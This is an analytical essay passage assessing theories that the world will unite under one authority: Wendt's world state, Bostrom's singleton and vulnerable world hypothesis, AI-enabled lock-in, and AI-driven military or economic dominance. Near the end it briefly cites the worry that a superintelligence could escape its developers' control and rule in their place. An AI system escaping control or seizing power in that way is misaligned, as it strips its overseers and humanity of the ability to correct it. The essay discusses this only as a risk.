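| World state | A common authority that enforces everyone's rights | He expects it to last |

Wendt treats the stages as problems to solve rather than as periods of history. States might skip a stage or solve several at once. They might also fall back, but he expects them eventually to regain the lost ground and advance further.

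One state could conquer the world, but Wendt argues that its rule would be stable only if it gave its subjects equal standing. If it did not, they might submit for a time, but sooner or later they would try to break away, and the world would again be divided into separate states. He applies this to the Second World War. Had the Axis powers conquered everyone, either their subjects would have revolted or the Axis would have had to recognise them as full members, which would have produced a stable world state.

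In Wendt's account, self-interest moves states from world society to collective security. Suppose countries A and B are at peace and hardly defend their border. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on that border, so A has a reason to defend B even if C has not threatened A. Wendt expects states that see this to survive more often than states that don't.

Wendt admits in the draft that the last step is the hardest. Collective security already protects everyone, so it is not obvious why states would also give up their sovereignty. He replies that protection a state can withdraw is charity rather than a right. Memories of earlier wars would discourage states from going back, and governments that claimed to respect everyone's rights would find it awkward to refuse to make that respect binding. Great powers would lose the most, but he thinks they will eventually agree because weaker states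 and groups such as al-Qaeda will acquire more dangerous weapons, and because smaller states can unite to form new great powers.

Wendt argues that strong states will share power once weak states can hurt them. But a great power can also respond with deterrence, sanctions, missile defences or a preventive attack. North Korea, which Wendt gives as an example of a growing threat, tested its first nuclear weapon three years after his article appeared. The United States responded with sanctions and negotiations, and became no more willing to put its own forces under a higher authority.

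### Choice, laws and accidents

Wendt helped to found constructivism, a school of thought in which the interests and identities of states depend on shared ideas and can change with them. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accuses him of abandoning it. Shannon argues that if people's ideas make the international system what it is, people can take it backwards as well as forwards, so a world state is possible but not inevitable. Wendt replies that people still choose the route and the speed. In their published exchange, Shannon also thinks that believing in a final destination undermines people's capacity to act, while Wendt argues that it gives them hope and makes them notice how their everyday actions help or hinder the outcome. Wendt had already conceded that Nazis and Bolsheviks used beliefs of this kind to justify some of the worst crimes in history.

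His answer leaves people free to decide how a world state comes about, but not whether it does. In his theory, any single generation can refuse a world state, but some generation must eventually accept one. That is believable only if the consequences of refusing keep getting worse, which depends on weapons and recognition working as he describes.

Karl Popper had raised a more basic difficulty in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which distinguished trends from scientific laws. A law applies wherever its conditions hold, so scientists can test it repeatedly, but a trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper noted that a trend can persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. One of his examples poses a problem for Wendt's comparison with a puppy. Someone who had only ever seen one caterpillar could not predict, however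 carefully they watched it, that it would turn into a butterfly. Biologists know what puppies become because they have seen many grow up, but the world has only one political history.

Popper also argued that history depends partly on future discoveries, which nobody can predict in detail without already having made them. This objection applies to Wendt because he assumes that war will keep getting more destructive. A cheap and reliable defence against missiles, for example, would make separate states safer and weaken one of the two main causes in his theory.

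Wendt acknowledges that we can't observe the end state from inside history. He suggests three kinds of evidence: Carneiro's counts of independent political units, the formation of existing states, and computer simulations. The counts are less helpful than he thinks, because the effective number of polities by population has shown no lasting fall since about AD 100. Existing states are better evidence because there are many of them, but most grew by conquest and had outsiders to fight. Simulation results depend on the designers' assumptions. In Turchin and colleagues' simulation, large states form but also break up.

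Another problem is that random events could divert the self-reinforcing process Wendt relies on. Tatum makes this objection in E-IR's *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, illustrating that kind of process with the familiar story of the QWERTY keyboard. Typewriter makers adopted the layout to slow typists down and stop the keys from jamming, and it has survived because so many people learned it that switching would cost too much. We can explain this afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it. Sovereign states may survive in the same way, even if something else would work better, because armies, tax offices and voters have all adapted to them.

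In *To the Pacific?*, Keeley suggests restating the theory in terms of probabilities, since the world might get stuck at an early stage or swing back and forth between two stages. Keeley adds that the comparison with a growing animal ignores the death rate, and that the theory can't be falsified because its defenders can always say we need to wait longer.

To illustrate how much depends on these possibilities, suppose that a divided world has a 10 per cent chance of uniting in any century.

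- If a world state never breaks up, the chance that one exists after 50 centuries is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent.
- If it has a 5 per cent chance of breaking up in any century, the world will in the long run be united for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or two thirds, of the time.
- If a divided humanity has a 2 per cent chance of dying out in any century, the chance that it ever unites is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83 per cent.

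A world state is close to certain only in the first case. Wendt therefore has to show both that something pushes the process forward and that nothing else can stop it.

### Whether separate states are enough

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama agrees with Hegel that people struggle for recognition, but he thinks liberal democracies can provide it within their own borders. A Danish citizen, for example, can vote and is protected by Danish courts, and does not obviously need recognition from Peru as well. Wendt replies that sovereignty is inherently unequal recognition, because each state can decide to kill foreigners without answering to them. He asks to whom the United States was accountable for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

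That point is strong for people whose country might be bombed, but weaker for citizens of powerful states, who would have to agree to the change. Wendt says that people may have an interest in recognition that they do not feel until something awakens it. This makes the premise hard to test, since he can interpret contentment as a need people have not yet noticed. The desire for respect could also work against a world state. Wendt includes great-power status among the things people seek, and Russians or Americans who value it would lose some of it by accepting equality with everyone else.

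Decolonisation is the largest test of Wendt's theory so far. Colonised peoples demanded recognition and got it by creating more states. Wendt counts this in his favour, because he thinks people can freely join a larger community only after others have accepted them as distinct. The Baltic countries fit this quite well. They left the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the European Union in 2004, although they kept their armies and the right to leave. Most former colonies have not joined a comparable union. If both a rise and a fall in the number of states support the theory, Wendt can't use the fall in Carneiro's figures as evidence for it.

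### Whether a world state would hold together

Wendt agrees with Kant that a world state could be despotic, but thinks its subjects would keep struggling until it recognised them as equals. He expects a lasting world state to have the milder problem of giving each voter very little influence. Large democracies already function despite this, and he thinks governments can also earn acceptance by protecting equal rights and making people better off.

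In Wendt's theory, groups need recognition from others, but a world state would have nobody outside it to provide this. He answers that its citizens and member countries could recognise it, and that it could define itself against its own past, as Germany today does against the Nazi state. This is also a possible reply to Turchin and Gavrilets, who expect a world state to fall apart for lack of an enemy. But Germany has neighbours who also remember that past, and a world state would have no neighbours. The memory of anarchy would probably fade as the people who had lived through it died.

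Wendt allows that shocks could break up a world state, and denies only that its own workings would necessarily do so. If one did break up, anarchy would return, and in his view the process of forming a world state would start again.

### The Security Council from 2012 to 2022

A recent critique tests Wendt's theory against a decade of UN Security Council practice. In 2012 the UN's members declared that the rule of law was the foundation of friendly relations between states. If Wendt is right, governments that keep appealing to common rules should gradually come to see themselves as one community.

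The permanent members of the UN Security Council kept appealing to international law. In June 2016 Russia and China issued a joint declaration on international law that defended the equality of sovereign states and opposed unilateral military intervention. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution, sponsored by 82 countries, demanding that it stop its attack on Ukraine. American officials said Russia had broken the UN Charter and misused its veto. Vladimir Putin replied that the United States was replacing international law with its own rules. By October, Joe Biden was calling the "rules-based order" the foundation of global peace, and each side presented itself as the defender of law for the whole world.

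The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott's contrast between two ideas of law explains how appeals to a common law can produce two rival communities instead of one. Law can be a set of rules within which people pursue their own aims, or a means to some common purpose. Governments that use law to build their preferred world order need allies who want the same order, and they start to treat those who want a different one as enemies.

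Most of the evidence is speeches, and leaders often cite the law when it suits them. Wendt could also reply that his theory allows for setbacks, and that ten years is short for a process that may take two hundred. But the decade's events are hard to reconcile with his idea that hypocrisy pushes states towards binding commitments. Russia and the United States both claimed to support universal rules throughout, and neither became noticeably more willing to let anyone enforce those rules against it.

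### Gains from cooperation

The American journalist Robert Wright makes a similar forecast in *Nonzero* (2000), but his argument relies mainly on self-interest. Wright argues that inventions such as writing, money and the telegraph keep creating chances for more people to gain by cooperating over longer distances. These interactions are non-zero-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or both can lose. To get the gains, people have to communicate and prevent cheating, and governments help with both. Political organisation therefore tends to spread as far as the possible gains do, and Wright expects it to reach the whole world. Shared dangers have the same effect, because everyone gains by avoiding them.

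Wright's idea of destiny leaves room for failure. He compares history to a poppy seed, which is in some sense meant to become a poppy even though many end up on bagels. This makes his claim easier to defend than Wendt's, but it does not show that a world state will form. Merchants in Chicago and Liverpool could trade wheat profitably under separate governments, and in Gancia and colleagues' model a single market regulator coexists with many small countries. Disarmament would benefit everyone too, but a government that knows this still can't tell whether its rivals will cheat, and secret weapons are hard to detect and can do serious harm. We should therefore expect common rules mostly where cheating is easy to detect or does little harm.

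### Possible and desirable

Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The Universal Republic* that a democratic world state is possible and desirable, which does not commit him to predicting one. He has much less to prove than Wendt, who must rule out every other lasting outcome to show that a world state is inevitable. Koenig-Archibugi needs to show only that there is a workable route with no fatal obstacle.

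Sceptics often say that global democracy faces an obstacle because democracy needs a population that is small, rich or culturally uniform. *Is Global Democracy Possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) disputes such claims with evidence from existing democracies. India is the most obvious counterexample. When it held its first general election in 1951 and 1952, most of its people were poor and illiterate, and they spoke hundreds of languages. It now has more than a sixth of the world's population. But India had inherited an army and a civil service from the British, and a national movement had already united much of the country against British rule, whereas a world state would have no foreign ruler to unite against.

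The democratic case for a world state is that people suffer from wars and pollution that other countries cause, but can't vote those countries' governments out. The usual reply is that every nation would be a minority in a world electorate, and might have to live under policies that most of its people rejected. A federal constitution could leave most matters to the member countries, though they would still disagree about which ones.

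Shannon could accept all of this, since he also thinks a world state is possible. If the outcome depends on what people choose, their reasons for wanting or fearing a world state matter more than they do in Wendt's theory. But good reasons for wanting a world state are a poor basis for predicting one. Most Americans favoured a world government in 1946, but no country ever gave up its armed forces to create one.

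## The long-run argument from technology and permanence

Wendt's theory relies on people's desire for recognition. Bostrom's argument does not, and it doesn't need a historical trend either, so someone who thinks political consolidation stopped in Roman times could still accept it. He argues that new technologies may create problems that only a single authority can solve, and may also give some authority the means to rule everywhere. Once a singleton exists it may never end, so it has to form only once.

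### Races that nobody can leave

In each of Bostrom's main examples, a power that holds back alone loses to those that don't. Arms races are expensive even if they never lead to war, and Bostrom thinks a race in future weapons could end in extinction. He also fears a race to colonise space. He cites a model by Hanson in which settlers who stop to use resources carefully fall behind those who put everything into reaching the next star. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that whoever gets ahead in space might gain a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to dominate everyone else without fighting.

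Undesirable evolution is the least familiar problem. Bostrom imagines a future in which people can copy their minds into computers and reproduce almost instantly. Copies that worked without rest, or replaced parts of themselves with more efficient specialised modules, would outcompete copies that kept time for friendship, art and jokes. The result might be a rich and inventive civilisation with nobody conscious left in it. Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, but he sees no guarantee that it will be avoided.

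A single country could tax such modules and subsidise the old way of life, but its economy would grow more slowly. Suppose two powers start with equal economies, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other accepts 2 per cent to protect leisure. After a century the second has 27 per cent of their combined economy, and after five centuries less than 1 per cent. A singleton could adopt the same policy without falling behind, because it would have no rivals.

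A society whose share shrinks can still survive, though. Rich countries already give up some growth for holidays and pensions, and faster-growing countries have not taken them over. Bostrom replies that much stronger competitors might eventually take what the others own, and would in any case use resources that could have supported better lives. He wants to end competition between groups, which Turchin and Gavrilets think keeps large societies cooperative. Without rivals, a world government could protect things that competition would destroy, but it could also neglect the cooperation that competition used to maintain.

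### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs require plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He thinks cities could not have survived for long if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

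His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
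- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means killing at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. So the hypothesis could be true even if humanity would survive.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction | A few people in a million want to use it | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
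| A safe first strike | Each power gains by attacking before the other does | An authority that can disarm states |
| Much worse global warming | Millions of people each gain from doing a little harm | Rules that every state has to enforce |
| A hidden danger | A technology that everyone thought safe causes a disaster | More caution by everyone who could use it |

Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Encryption would give little protection, because the cameras would record what people typed. The same system would give a government much of what it needed to rule the whole world.

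Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, the world might not need a full singleton. An authority would have to settle only the most dangerous disputes, and Bostrom says that a superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough in theory. In practice, an authority that could force every state to watch its citizens continuously would be close to controlling everything else.

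### Whether need is enough

The nuclear talks after 1945 are evidence that states can fail to create an authority they badly need. Bostrom adds that getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved the superpowers more than ten trillion dollars, but even that did not bring them to an agreement. He concludes that the world should prepare before the next danger appears, but the failed talks are a reason to doubt that it will.

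Governments may also have too little time to understand a danger, negotiate and build institutions, since a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

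A vulnerable world can end in devastation instead of a singleton. If half of such worlds formed a singleton in time, the chance of one would be 50 per cent, even though every world that escaped disaster had one. Survivors of a partial disaster might try again to form one, with more public support. But the two world wars, the closest examples so far, led only to the League of Nations and the United Nations, neither of which was a singleton.

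### Treaties and defences instead

Better defences could make some dangers manageable without a world authority. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very good vaccines could protect people from an engineered pandemic, and that no familiar government is likely to use mass surveillance well. Bostrom also wants to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine for it. He doubts such measures would be enough if attack remained much easier than defence. It is unclear whether it will remain so in biology.

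Treaties could help prevent a race in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory there, but governments disagree about whether it allows mining. *How to make the future better*, a LessWrong post, suggests promoting a shared interpretation under which seizing resources is clearly illegal, and Forethought suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement. Such an agreement should be easier to reach while nobody knows who would win the race. It would also be easier to verify than a ban on secret laboratories, since other countries can see rocket launches.

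AI might also make treaties more reliable. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes two countries that build a treaty into all the AI systems running their armies and police. Each country would inspect the other's systems to check that they would obey the treaty. If the inspections worked, neither side would have to trust the other's intentions, as Baruch and Gromyko's governments would have had to. But if such a treaty covered all major powers and nobody could leave it, it would itself be a singleton, the stable alliance on Bostrom's list. It would be an alternative to a singleton only if it covered just a few subjects or expired after a fixed time.

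### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose that a divided world has a 1 per cent chance of forming a singleton in any century. If singletons never end, the chance that one has formed within 100 centuries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

and it keeps rising towards certainty. Now suppose that a singleton also has a 5 per cent chance of ending in any century. In the long run, the world must become united as often as it breaks up, so, as in the calculation for Wendt's world state, the share of time it spends united is

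0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

or about 17 per cent. Other chances of ending give very different results:

| Chance of ending per century | Average life of a singleton | Chance that one exists after 100 centuries | Share of time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Endless | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 43% | 50% |
| 5% | 2,000 years | 17% | 17% |
| 20% | 500 years | 5% | 5% |

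Half of the large polities in Taagepera's data fell below half of their peak size within 130 years. A singleton that fragile would have about a 41 per cent chance of ending in any given century, and the world would be united only about 2 per cent of the time.

Bostrom's hypothesis is only that a singleton will form, and the chance that at least one has formed within 100 centuries is 63 per cent in every row. But if a singleton is not permanent, the hypothesis could come true and matter little, because the world might be divided again a few centuries later. The 1 per cent chance of formation per century is also invented. If it were 0.01 per cent, the chance of a singleton forming within 100 centuries would be only 1 per cent.

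### What could make exit rare

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, say that a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in when uncertainty about it drops from high to much lower. Human extinction would count, and so would settlers scattering through space until nobody could ever coordinate them. A singleton does not have to lock in its values, since a world democracy could last forever while its values kept changing. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel's own definition of lock-in requires a singleton that is run by AI and whose values do not change.

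Past regimes changed when rulers died, officials pursued their own aims, or foreigners intervened. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove all three sources of change. A government could train an AI to pursue its constitution and store identical copies in many places, with error correction to keep them from degrading. In a new situation, it could start several fresh copies of the original, inform each about the situation in a different way, and follow the majority. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

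The officials could be copies too, which would solve the Persian kings' problem with their satraps. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. Rulers could also design later generations to support the regime. They would then hardly need to watch them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with uncontested power could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation.

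That conclusion is about feasibility, and it assumes that developers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is unsolved, and that an AI's values might shift as it learns, as people's do. An institution could prevent such a shift by banning some kinds of philosophy, or even all technological progress, but a ban on progress might leave the institution unable to survive a new threat.

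To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a singleton could have no more than about a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending in each century. Nobody has run an institution or computer system for long enough to know whether such reliability is possible. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, written by a proponent of the lock-in argument, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since made the argument in much more detail. *Against Maxipok* (2026) describes some lock-in of values, institutions and power as highly likely in the coming century.

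Lock-in could also keep the world divided. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely. Permanence therefore supports the singleton hypothesis only if a singleton is likely to form before division becomes permanent.

### Succession, factions and decay

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes ended either through foreign conquest or because new leaders relaxed the system, as happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. In a summary on his blog, Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that such regimes have to learn from freer countries to avoid falling behind, but this exposes future leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with.

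Isolated societies are the closest available test. *Singleton the risks and benefits of one world governments* suggests Tokugawa Japan as an example, while warning that no past case fits well. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign contact and ruled for more than 250 years, then fell within 15 years of the arrival of American warships in 1853, so outside pressure seems to have mattered a great deal. The same post also suggests, from an informal reading of history, that dictatorships are not very stable, but most of those dictatorships had neighbouring states, which a world government would not have.

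Internal conflict could still end a singleton. One commenter on the post points out that conflicts between states would probably become conflicts between interest groups, regions and religions within one state. Effective surveillance could stop a popular rebellion, but the people who control it could use it against one another. Replacing these people with AI would help only if no faction could secretly change the AI's instructions.

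Hanson also expects decay. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* compares governments to large software systems, which become harder to change as their parts become more interdependent, until someone replaces them entirely. He cites Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who found that the risk of collapse in premodern states rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. *A Brief Chat on World Government* describes one way this decay could be fatal even without rivals, in which standards slip until the government can no longer survive two crises at once.

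However, rivals often finish off a decaying state, and a singleton would have no rivals. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that a harmful world government could last for that reason, though he expected the first attempt to end badly because it would promise too much and inspire little loyalty. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that existing forms of government probably could not hold a world together for long, but a much more competent form might. A world government run by people in the usual way therefore probably belongs near the bottom of the table, and only a radically different kind could belong near the top.

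### Distance in space

Settlers in other star systems would be very hard to govern. Marchetti and Ausubel's rule is that an empire can extend 14 days' travel from its capital. For a government that sent orders at the speed of light, that would be about 360 billion kilometres, or 80 times the distance to Neptune. The nearest star is more than 100 times as far away as that limit. The rule is doubtful, but a governor who has to wait over eight years for a reply will have to make most decisions alone.

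Bostrom's idea of sending only settlers designed to obey would have to be extremely reliable. With 1,000 settlements and a 1 in 500 chance that each breaks away, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one does, and its descendants could then spread without restraint. Bostrom would raise the standard of verification as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. His other suggestion, waiting to expand, would help only if the singleton could stop everyone else from leaving.

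If settlers left for other star systems before a singleton formed, one might never form. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that whoever first claimed a star system might keep it indefinitely. If humanity were as likely in any century to scatter in this way as to form a singleton, the chance that a singleton ever formed would be one half, no matter how permanent it would be.

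### One failure for everyone

Bostrom grants that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, with no better-run society left to copy or flee to. Unlike a country with a ruinous economic system today, it would also have no rivals to overtake or invade it. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin stresses that people would lose their most practical protection against bad policies if they could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating. He also argues that the world can solve its problems without a world government.

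Caplan fears deliberate oppression more than mistakes. In a passage from *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that he reproduces on Econlib (2008), he guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He thinks that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could lead to a worse one. 80,000 Hours notes that such a regime would face serious obstacles, since it would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and social change.

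Hanson's objection applies even to a well-meaning world government. When many countries compete, some will try what others reject, and the rest can copy whatever works. If a world government bans a useful technology or space colonisation, no other country can show that the ban was a mistake.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, and need not be as rigid as a large bureaucracy. This would protect people from a province's mistakes, but not from the central government's, because the variety would last only as long as the central government allowed it. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* proposes federal government on Earth and in space as an answer to Deudney's fear that colonising space would lead to war and despotism. Provinces with their own powers could better resist a bad central government. But if they could overthrow it, the central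 government would lack the power to prevent internal threats, and so would not be a singleton.

Another reply is that the present system is also dangerous and hard to leave. *Are competing nation states already in lock-in?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that competition may already have trapped states, because any that stopped seeking power would lose out to the others. The comparison then depends on the risks of extinction and permanent tyranny under each system, for which nobody has reliable figures. If a world government reduced the chance of extinction from 10 to 4 per cent, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would find it worth accepting up to 6 percentage points more risk of permanent tyranny.

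The prospect of permanence also makes a singleton harder to create by consent, because a country that joined could never reverse the decision if it proved to be a mistake. The countries that set up the satellite organisation Intelsat began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones several years later. *How to make the future better* says that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Governments might accept a world authority on similar terms, but it would not be a singleton while they could still let the agreement lapse.

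## Whether advanced AI would unite or divide political power

Few countries would willingly join a world authority they could never leave. Advanced AI could put them under enough pressure to join, or make their consent unnecessary. One state, company or AI system might gain a decisive military lead, or one economy might outgrow the rest of the world combined. A government might use AI to watch and administer people at any distance. Rival powers might also create a common authority because they feared the technology. But AI could also strengthen small states and armed groups, and so divide power further.

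### A decisive lead from automated research

The argument that AI could give one group a decisive lead starts with the speed of research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third. If AI could do researchers' work, began by doing 1 per cent as much research as people, and increased its output tenfold each year, it would match them after two years and do ten times as much after three.

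According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, believers in a decisive lead expect the leader's AI to build a better AI, which builds a better one still, so that a small lead widens. They expect the leader then to use its AI to develop weapons, such as missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, until it can easily disarm its rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in this way without anyone having planned it.

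The project need not belong to a state, though Forethought thinks a company is the least likely to succeed, because its government has far more force and can monitor it and take it over. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might escape its developers' control and rule in their place.

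### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A state with by far the best AI would still have to worry about nuclear retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to remove that danger: destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles. Submarines make it very hard to destroy all the weapons at once. Radar hardly works through seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so finding most of the submarines isn't enough. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not networked, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be easier targets.

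Suppose that an enemy has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on land, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is

0.99¹¹⁰ = 33 per cent

For a 99 per cent chance of complete success, each attack would have to be 99.99 per cent reliable. A single breakthrough, such as a sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean, could expose them all at once, but the attacker could never have tested it in a real nuclear war.

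*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how tempting a first strike is. If π is the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt, an attack pays only if victory is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, victory would have to be worth about 205 when π is 33%, but only about 2 when π is 99%. The paper argues that no such deterrent restrains a race for AGI, because the loser cannot hit back. But the loser would be unable to hit back only if AGI had already made its nuclear weapons useless, which is the point in dispute.

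The defender could use AI too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection, and so help preserve deterrence. For example, a navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead could still be dangerous. The risk is greatest if the lead opens suddenly, because countermeasures take time to build. One mildly reassuring precedent is that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, and no president tried to exploit this. However, the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so sinking its submarines would not by itself have disarmed it.

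Rivals could also act before a lead became decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which great powers threaten to disable any project that comes close to dominance. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing the other's data centres while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction. But they think either country might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

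Theft would be less dangerous than bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that current security cannot stop a state from stealing a model. Other countries might also force a leading country to share its AI by threatening war or withholding parts it needs to make chips.

The leading state could promise not to abuse its advantage, but Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why rivals would find this hard to believe. The gain from breaking the promise could outweigh any penalty arranged in advance, and a later government might not share the intentions of the one that made it. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. A rival that feared one might attack anyway, so trying to create a singleton by gaining such an advantage could cause a war without producing one.

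### How close the rivals are

A decisive lead has to grow from a smaller one, and the leads in 2026 were small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, based on Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

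Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reported a wider gap. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28 per cent below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the company had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the harder tests reveal a difference that the easier ones hid. Even so, the increase from 3 to 28 per cent mostly reflects the change in tests.

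Time is a better measure, since percentages from different tests are not comparable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag might reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

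The leading American laboratories are close to one another too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62 on the new index, three points behind Anthropic's model. China has even more competitors. Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong developers there in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The gap between the two countries in computing power is much wider. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's AI chip cluster capacity at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. This gap would matter more if AI took over research, because computing power would then determine how many AI researchers a country could run.

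### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Today's large economies grow at roughly constant rates, so two that grow equally fast keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AGI would change this, because an economy could use its output to build more workers, in the form of AI and robots. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. If an economy starts at size Y₀, its size after t years is

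Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the speed of growth. Suppose that one country has 60 per cent of world output, the rest of the world trades freely as a single economy, and k is 0.001. The leader then starts by growing at 6 per cent a year and the others at 4 per cent.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
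| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the formula gives infinite output, so actual growth would have to slow before then. The leader also has to start with more than half of world output, or the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US lead in AI could raise that share above half, much as Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

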